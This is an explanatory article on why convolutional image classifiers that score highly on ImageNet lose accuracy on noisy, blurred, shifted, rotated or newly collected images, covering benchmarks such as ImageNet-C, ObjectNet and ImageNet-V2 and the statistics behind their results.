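# Why convolutional networks score highly on ImageNet yet fail on altered images

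## What are convolutional networks, ImageNet and distribution shift?

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across an image and combines their outputs over many layers. From 2012 onwards, these networks drove rapid progress in image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph. Researchers measured that progress mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. In 2015, a team at Microsoft reported a lower error rate on ImageNet than that of a trained person. But these networks lose much of their accuracy on photographs that are blurry, noisy, rotated or even just newly collected.

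Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed how abrupt the loss can be in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. One copy trained on pictures with uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount from a fixed range. It beat human observers on new pictures with the same noise. Another copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. It did well on new pictures with that noise, but on uniform noise it was only about as accurate as random guessing (1 in 16, or 6.25%). The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The researchers tested people only on uniform noise, but informal comparisons led them to expect similar human scores on both.

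### From pixels to a class

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The simplest neural networks connect every unit to every pixel and ignore which pixels are neighbours. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining such a network gives exactly the same accuracy, although the images now look like static.

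A convolutional network builds the neighbourhood in. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, which usually replaces negative values with zero. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum:

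output(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q)), with p and q each running from 0 to 2.

Here x stands for the pixels, w for the nine weights and b for the constant. In an example from the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), an input of 10 × 10 pixels gives an output of 8 × 8, because a 3 × 3 window fits in eight positions along each side. All 64 outputs share the same nine weights. If each output had its own connection to all 100 pixels, the layer would need 6,400 weights. Because the weights are shared, the filter's response also moves when an object moves across the picture, so the network does not have to learn to detect the same edge separately at each position.

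Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own map of responses. Every filter in the next layer takes all of these maps as input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that most first-layer filters in their networks had become edge or texture detectors. Deeper layers respond to larger regions of the image. After two layers of 5 × 5 filters, one output depends on four pixels in each direction around its centre, as artint.info's *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains.

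Striding and pooling both shrink the maps. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the map's width and height. Pooling replaces a small block of responses with a single number, usually the largest or the average. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes the benefit of pooling as a local tolerance to shifts. If an edge moves by a pixel or so, the largest response in the block often stays the same. This tolerance covers only small movements, and pooling gives no comparable protection against noise or blur.

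The last layer produces one score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j.

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest value. The values add up to one for any input, so the network assigns one of its classes even to an image of pure static.

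The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, and a loss function, typically the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class, measures how wrong it was. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training took He and colleagues three to four weeks for their large models, with about 80 passes through the training images. They varied the images with random crops, mirror images and altered colours, but didn't add noise or blur. This procedure doesn't require the network to use the cues that a person would use, so the network can learn any regularity that lowers the loss on the training images.

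Two newer kinds of model now compete with convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. An image-text model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learns to match images from the web with their captions, and can then classify an image by choosing which of several short descriptions fits it best.

### ImageNet and how it counts errors

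The full ImageNet collection holds over 14 million images in almost 22,000 categories. Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller set behind an annual contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version in use since 2012, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. Researchers use another 50,000 images for validation, which means comparing models during development. The final test uses 100,000 more, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The classes range from everyday objects to closely related categories, including about 120 breeds of dog.

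ImageNet's organisers typed the class names into image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the named object. They collected the validation and test images by the same method as the training images, and split them at random. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects. The contest therefore let a program name five classes per image and counted an error only if the label was not among them. The percentage of images it got wrong under this rule is its top-5 error. Top-1 error is the percentage for which its first answer was wrong. The best single network of He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images and a top-1 error of 21.59%. Accuracy is 100% minus the error.

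Convolutional networks began winning the contest in 2012 with AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network as five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with 60 million weights. AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, the contest's last year. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that the best models had a top-5 error below 1% by 2023.

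### The human-level claim of 2015

In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues combined six convolutional networks and reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test images. They compared this with a human error of 5.1% and wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first result to surpass human performance on the task.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute. Russakovsky and colleagues had built a web page for the task that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 sample photographs for each class. A second labeller practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong. Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's co-authors, recalls having to learn a lot about dog breeds to compete with a network on this task.

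With only 1,500 images, chance makes the person's 5.1% error rate uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way. The networks led by 0.16 points, or two or three images in that sample, which seems little more than a tie with one well-prepared person. Researchers later measured people on ImageNet more thoroughly.

The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Of the first labeller's mistakes, 37% involved fine-grained categories such as dog breeds, and 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. These mistakes reflect gaps in knowledge of the list more than failures of sight. For GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, 21% of errors involved small or thin objects and 13% involved photographs with an added colour or contrast filter. Russakovsky and colleagues traced none of the labeller's errors to either cause, so the study that supplied the human benchmark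 already contained a first sign of brittleness. They also warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

### I.i.d. testing and distribution shift

As is standard in machine learning, the ImageNet contest takes its test images from the same source as its training images. Formally, this is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Let P(x, y) be the probability of drawing image x with label y. Under the i.i.d. assumption, every training and test example is drawn independently from P. ImageNet comes close to this, but its training classes vary in size while each class has exactly 100 test images.

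Under that assumption, a test score is a very reliable estimate of a network's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on further images drawn from P. For a network fixed in advance and a test of m images, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the measured accuracy differing from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2mε²). With 100,000 test images and an ε of one percentage point, this bound is about four in a billion. It does not cover accuracy on images drawn from a different distribution.

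Distribution shift here means a difference between a model's training images and its test images, with the correct labels unchanged. The joint distribution of images and labels can be written as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is the probability of each image and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the image. The shift replaces P(x) with a different distribution Q(x) but leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so the correct label for a blurry photograph of a dog is still "dog". Packt's *Being robust against dataset shift* calls this special case covariate shift, and 1Cademy's *Covariate Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. It differs from label shift, where the classes become more or less common, and from concept shift, where the definitions of the labels can change, according to Dive into Deep Learning's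 *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

The definition no longer applies when there is enough noise to wipe out the dog altogether, because the image then no longer determines a label. This is one reason researchers test people on the same distorted images. If people still answer correctly, the image must still contain the information needed to label it.

A good i.i.d. score does not guarantee a good score after such a shift. Let a(x) be the probability that a given network is right about image x. The network's accuracy is the average of a(x), weighted by P(x) on ordinary images and by Q(x) after the shift. These two averages can differ by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of images. If the shift is slight, that distance is small, so accuracy cannot fall far. But web photographs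 almost never look like photographs under heavy noise, so for those the distance is close to 1, which allows almost any change in accuracy. Two networks could agree on every ordinary photograph, and so get identical ImageNet scores, while one does well on noisy photographs and the other does badly.

We therefore can't guarantee anything about a network's performance on the new images without a further assumption about how P and Q relate, as 1Cademy's *Distribution Shift* also notes. Even without a guarantee, failure is not inevitable. People recognise objects through distortions they have never seen before, and Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that robust recognition is possible in principle. Experiments are needed to measure how much performance a particular network loses.

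### Distortions, natural shifts and attacks

Experimenters have changed the images in different ways, and results for one kind of change do not always hold for another. Artificial distortions are edits to existing pictures, such as noise, blur or reduced contrast. The experimenter can keep the original label and increase the distortion step by step. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, lowered contrast from 100% to 1% over eight levels. But few cameras produce images with exactly these defects.

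Natural shifts use unedited images, such as photographs from another time, place or method of collection, or pictures in another style, such as drawings. These are closer than edited images to the images a deployed system receives, but the results are harder to interpret because many things change at once and someone has to label the new images. A drop in accuracy may reflect harder images or worse labels as well as a weakness of the network.

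Adversarial examples are images that an attacker has altered to make a network answer wrongly. The attacker uses the network itself to search for the change, which is often too small for a person to notice. Random noise is generated without using the network, so it tests typical performance, while an attacker searches for the worst case. Within the same limits on the size of the change, accuracy under a perfect attack can never be higher than accuracy under random noise, and it can be far lower, even for a network that copes well with noise.

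## How much accuracy do convolutional networks lose when images change?

ResNet-50's top answer is correct for about 76% of ImageNet's validation images. Its average accuracy falls to about 39% when researchers add noise, blur, simulated bad weather or compression to the same images. The loss depends heavily on the kind of change. Moving an image by one pixel usually changes only a few per cent of a network's answers. Photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions lowered the accuracy of the leading networks of 2019 by 40 to 45 percentage points. The best models of 2025 and 2026 lose much less accuracy on most of these tests, but some geometric changes still reduce it a lot.

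### Noise, blur, weather and compression

The best-known test of distortions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of distortion, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 altered copies of every picture:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise).
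- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The rules discourage training on these distortions because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles distortions it wasn't trained on.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the same error rate on both would not mean the same robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same distortion. If E(s, c) is the network's top-1 error on distortion c at severity s, its corruption error is

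CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums running over s = 1 to 5.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of images at the five severities of some blur, and a newer network misclassifies 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90%. The totals are 400 and 300, so the newer network's corruption error is 300/400, or 75%. If its corruption error on fog were 65%, its mean over these two types would be 70%.

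ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, which means that its error rate, averaged across corruption types, is 76.7% of AlexNet's. Multiplying its score for each type by AlexNet's published error rate gives ResNet-50's own error rate. The corresponding accuracy ranges from about 23% under impulse noise and 26% under glass blur to 68% under changed brightness.

But a network can have a lower mCE simply because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, distorted or not. Relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each network's error on clean images:

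Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

In the example above, suppose the clean error is 40% for AlexNet and 20% for the newer network. AlexNet's error then rises by 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points, and the newer network's by 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70. Both sets add up to 200, so the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer network makes a quarter fewer mistakes on blurred images, but it loses as much accuracy to blur as AlexNet does.

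ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on distorted ones, a loss of 35 points, while ResNet-50's falls by 37 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to distortion had barely changed between the two networks, and that higher overall accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

The relative measure also has a weakness, because it makes inaccurate networks look better than they are. AlexNet gets only about 11% of images right under Gaussian noise, so its accuracy can't fall much further. A network that guessed at random would get a perfect score of zero, because its accuracy would not drop. The total number of errors matters more when choosing a network to use on foggy roads, while the relative measure is more useful for checking whether recognition has become more stable.

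Some convolutional networks of the time did not follow this pattern. DenseNet-121, in which layers pass their outputs to many later layers, makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a relative mCE of 92.8%. The much larger ResNeXt-101 has a relative mCE of 80.1% and an mCE of 62.2%.

Scores have since improved a great deal. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) gives an ImageNet-C error score of 42.5 for CPolyNeXt-L, a convolutional network that uses polynomials in place of the usual non-linear functions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, trained on unlabelled images. This model classifies at least 80% of the distorted images correctly, so the best models' scores can't differ much on this test.

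Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) still found weak spots in a newer test, *VLM-RobustBench*. They altered the pictures in multiple-choice questions in 133 ways and tested 11 vision-language models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. On the more visual of their two question sets, most mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, and even a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which a person may hardly notice, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image to a different resolution. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by between 44 and 51 points, so resampling could destroy most of the benefit of having a picture.

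### Shifts of a few pixels

A network can also change its answer when the picture hardly changes. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet images by a single pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed. In one version, they shrank each image until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black 224 × 224 pixel background, and then moved it by one pixel. People cannot see the difference, but the top answer changed for 11% to 29% of the images, depending on the network.

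A small picture in a black frame is an unusual input for these networks, so the frame might cause the effect. Azulay and Weiss therefore also imitated how images are prepared for training. They cut a random square out of each image, resized it to fill the input, and moved the square by one pixel. This changed the answer for about 5% to 14% of images, so unusual framing accounts for much of the effect but not all. These percentages measure changed answers rather than lost accuracy, since a shift can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The changes matter mainly because designers expected convolution to make networks tolerant of movement.

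Gradual changes in size have a similar effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. In the sequences that changed the image's scale, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, switched its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models on images shifted as if the camera had turned slightly, so that a column of pixels disappears on one side and a new one enters on the other. The table gives the share of images for which a random shift changes the model's answer, and the share for which at least one of the allowed shifts does. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network from 2022, OpenCLIP is an image-text model, and DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3.

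| Model | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 14% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 6% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 15% | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 7% | 16% |

ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 are more than twice as stable as ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50, although it was trained on about two billion captioned images. Shifman and Weiss also tested the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that other software often uses as input. For each test image, they used these representations to find the most similar of about 1,300 other images of the same class. For roughly 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed which image OpenCLIP or DINOv2 rated most similar. This is a demanding test, because several images of one class can be almost equally similar.

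Redesigning a network can greatly reduce the accuracy it loses when images shift. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, trained a small vision transformer that classifies 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 70.9% when an adversary picks the worst whole-pixel shift for each image, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. A version redesigned to be stable under shifts scored 81.8% and fell only to 81.3% on the same test.

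### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Rotating an object in three dimensions changes its outline and hides some of its parts, which alters the image far more than a small shift does. In 2019, Alcorn and others rendered 3D models of familiar objects at many angles and found that two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, misclassified most of the poses.

*Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) extended the experiment to 38 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its ObjectPose set has 27,540 images of 17 objects, each rotated about one of three axes and placed on three backgrounds. The networks were 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points less accurate on rotated objects than on the same objects within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Accuracy was lowest when the object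 was rotated by 90 degrees out of the plane of the image. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained with 300 million images, was the most accurate, but it still classified a tank rotated by 90 degrees as a shield.

These losses are measured from an unusually high starting score, because Abbas and Deny chose only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. Some views also contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. A jeep seen from below, for example, could be almost any car. The study has no human scores to show how many of the errors come from such views.

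The networks lost less accuracy on real objects. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. People who walk around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the videos probably contain few of the hardest views.

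Networks lose more accuracy when changes combine. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also resized them, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy after rotation by the accuracy after resizing predicted the accuracy after both changes well. By this rule, a network that is right 80% of the time after rotation and 70% after resizing would be right 56% of the time after both. Tests that make one change at a time may therefore understate the losses in everyday scenes, where several things change at once.

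Orientation still affects newer systems. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, turning images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their highest severity. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) also found that the accuracy of large vision-language models on simple tasks depends on an object's position and orientation. These experiments changed images in two dimensions, so they do not give an updated figure for objects rotated in three dimensions.

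### ObjectNet: household objects in odd places

Networks may do worse on rendered objects partly because the images look artificial. In 2019 Barbu and others tried to get the same variety from real photographs. They paid online workers to photograph objects at home with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright in a room, whereas the resulting set, ObjectNet, might show it lying on a bed. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On those 113, the leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

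Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of this drop came from how Barbu and others ran the test. ImageNet pictures mostly show a single object from close up, while ObjectNet pictures often contain several things, and a network may name the wrong one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and tested six convolutional networks on only the contents of the box. Borji (2021), in the fuller analysis *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, reported that this raised accuracy 10 to 15 points above the published scores. The gain was 20 to 30 points when Borji ran the full and cropped images through the same code. This second comparison isolates the effect of cropping better, but the full images scored lower in it than in the published results, possibly because Barbu and others had averaged over several altered versions of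 each image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even after adding the most optimistic gain to the best published scores. The box also means that a person has already found the object for the network. But some of the remaining errors come from problems in the dataset. Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and pictures that people could hardly identify. The original drop of 40 to 45 points therefore reflects clutter and poor images as well as difficulty in recognising an object from an unfamiliar side.

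### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Researchers often report ObjectNet together with three other sets of unedited pictures. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). ImageNet-Sketch has drawings for all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes with real photographs that its makers chose because a classifier mislabels them. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls these photographs "natural adversarial examples".

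Hendrycks and others built ImageNet-A by collecting photographs and keeping those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-50's score on the set is therefore close to zero by design, and it does not show how often that network fails on ordinary photographs. Another network's score is the chance that it is right given that ResNet-50 was wrong. Suppose two networks are each right on 75% of the candidate photographs, and only the first network's failures are kept. The first network now scores 0%. The second would still score 75% if its errors were independent of the first's, but 0% if it failed on exactly the same photographs. A high score on ImageNet-A can therefore mean that a network is better than ResNet-50 or only that it makes different mistakes. Close relatives of ResNet-50 are at a particular disadvantage because they are likely to share its mistakes.

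Recent scores on these sets vary widely, even among convolutional networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. CPolyNeXt-B is a smaller version of the convolutional network described above. One copy of ConvNeXt-L was trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection, and the other was trained to imitate DINOv3.

| Test set | CPolyNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L, from labels | ConvNeXt-L, from DINOv3 | DINOv3 |
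|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 42.8 | – | – | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.0 | 58.4 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.0 | – | – | 71.3 |
| ObjectNet | – | 55.0 | 59.3 | 79.0 |

The figures come from *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* and *DINOv3*, which used different image sizes and procedures, so small differences mean little. The two copies of ConvNeXt-L make a fairer comparison. They have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet's validation images with corrected labels (89.6% and 88.9%), but they are 23 points apart on ImageNet-R and only about four points apart on ObjectNet. Learning from DINOv3 helped far more with artworks than with household objects in odd positions.

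Test sets with "ImageNet" in their names are not always equally hard, either. *TailProp* (2026), for example, scores ImageNet-Sketch over all 1,000 classes but ImageNet-A over only 200, so a model has fewer wrong classes to choose from on ImageNet-A.

### Rankings change with the strength of the shift

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain finished artworks, so researchers cannot use them to find how much an image's style must change before a network fails. ImageNet-C has graded severities, but its distortions are simple edits. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches using the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained small add-ons to the generator that work like sliders. One slider might gradually add snow to a scene, and another might gradually turn a photograph into a painting. The benchmark has about 192,000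 images, covering eight changes of style and six of weather, each at five strengths.

A strong change of style can erase the object from a generated image. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such failures automatically, and human reviewers found that about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class. The filter relies on CLIP and DINOv2, so it may favour images that are easy for these models.

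In a test of more than 40 classifiers, the ranking of the models could depend on how strongly the images were changed. With a light painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures in the comparison, including the convolutional networks ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt, but with a strong painting style it did worse than they did. With a cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. The average over all shifts and strengths doesn't show the transformer's advantage on lightly painted images. Its relative corruption error was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for ResNet-152 and 0.69 for ConvNeXt.

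ImageNet-C's corruption error can hide the same kind of difference, because it adds up the errors at all five severities. A network with errors of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90% gets the same score as one with 50% at every severity, since both add up to 250. The first would be much better for a camera that is usually only slightly out of focus.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength of alteration at which a model misclassifies it. Failures build up gradually as snow is added, whereas many images fail at about the same moderate strength of the cartoon style, possibly because ImageNet has a "comic book" class that a network may start to choose once a picture looks enough like a drawing.

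## Does progress on ImageNet carry over to new images?

Researchers spent most of a decade comparing networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They kept the designs and settings that scored best, so some of the improvement might have come from fitting those particular images rather than from better recognition. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no network trains on the validation images.

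Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out inflated scores when teams use the same images to choose between networks. Suppose a team tries 1,000 networks that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their scores vary independently. With 50,000 images, chance typically moves each score by about 0.2 percentage points, but the best score would be about 0.6 points too high. Years of tuning could add more, because each round builds on choices that earlier scores influenced.

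### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for overfitting by building ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 images, ten for each class. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, searching Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. The grids also contained some original validation images.

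An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, then removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Every model tested did worse on the new images, with top-1 accuracy falling by about 11 to 14 points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, which is between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners on the original images.

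To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let P and Q be the distributions that their images come from. Then

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(P)] + [acc(P) − acc(Q)] + [acc(Q) − acc(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new images are harder on average. The third is the generalisation gap, which comes only from which images happened to be sampled. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most one point either way, so random sampling cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

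The other two gaps are hard to separate for a single network, because nobody has a fresh sample of images from P. But overfitting should be visible across many networks. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should make them lose more accuracy than earlier ones when the images are replaced. In the extreme case, scores would keep rising on the old images and stay flat on the new ones.

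Recht and colleagues found no such pattern. The rankings hardly changed: ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, came 21st on both sets. A straight line also predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones, close to its measured score of 67.0%. Because the slope is above 1, a ten-point lead on the old images becomes a lead of about eleven points on the new ones. The later networks therefore lost slightly less accuracy, whereas overfitting would have made them lose more. Recht and colleagues found an even steeper slope, 1.69, when they rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers had probably tuned their networks on CIFAR-10 even more than on ImageNet.

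This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, because the slope would not change if tuning had inflated every network's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that checking for it would require a truly i.i.d. test set.

### Were the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different rules to choose the images. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

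| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (ImageNet-V2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A small error in matching selection frequencies could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy. The matching looked sound at first because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, slightly below that of ImageNet-V2.

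Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per image, which gives only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, whereas the new candidates came straight from a search. An unclear candidate could therefore get into the new set because a few workers happened to select it.

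Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 80% of all workers would select it, or unclear, meaning 60% would. A clear image has a 30% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and an unclear one has 12%. Now suppose that three quarters of the original images are clear, but only a quarter of the candidates are. Among 1,000 originals, about 227 clear and 30 unclear images would get eight votes, compared with about 76 clear and 91 unclear images among 1,000 candidates. Although all these images have the same number of votes, 88% of the originals with eight votes are clear, compared with 45% of the candidates. Their true selection frequencies average 78% for the originals and 69% for the candidates.

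Researchers cannot detect this bias from the original votes, because those votes were used for the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that landed heads every time. The ten flips make these coins look rigged, and only new flips would show that they are fair.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened the workers, but the new images now scored clearly lower than the originals. The original data also fitted their explanation. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

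They then estimated how networks would score if the two sets had the same true selection frequencies. Reweighting the images by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes leave some noise, so they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By this estimate, the matching error caused about 8 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

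The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that later networks lose less accuracy than earlier ones. But a slope near 1 still means that gains on the old images carry over almost in full, whereas strong overfitting would push the slope well below 1. After the correction, any constant inflation of scores can be no larger than the remaining 3.6 points, unless the new images are easier in some other way.

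### People lose almost nothing on the new images

If the new images are also harder for people, the drop in accuracy is little evidence of a weakness specific to networks. To check this, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on images from both sets (*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, 2020).

The researchers first had to decide what counts as a correct answer. An ImageNet photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a coffee mug, which have their own classes. In one picture labelled "picket fence", the fence stands behind a groom and a woman in a gown. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images from the two sources and marked each as right or wrong. Of the original validation images, 18.2% had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches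 any of an image's correct labels, was typically about nine points higher than top-1 accuracy.

Some official labels are wrong. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate, made with the help of bird experts, that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images are mislabelled. ImageNet's organisers found a much lower error rate in their own check, five in 1,500 images, probably because it takes an expert to tell similar species apart.

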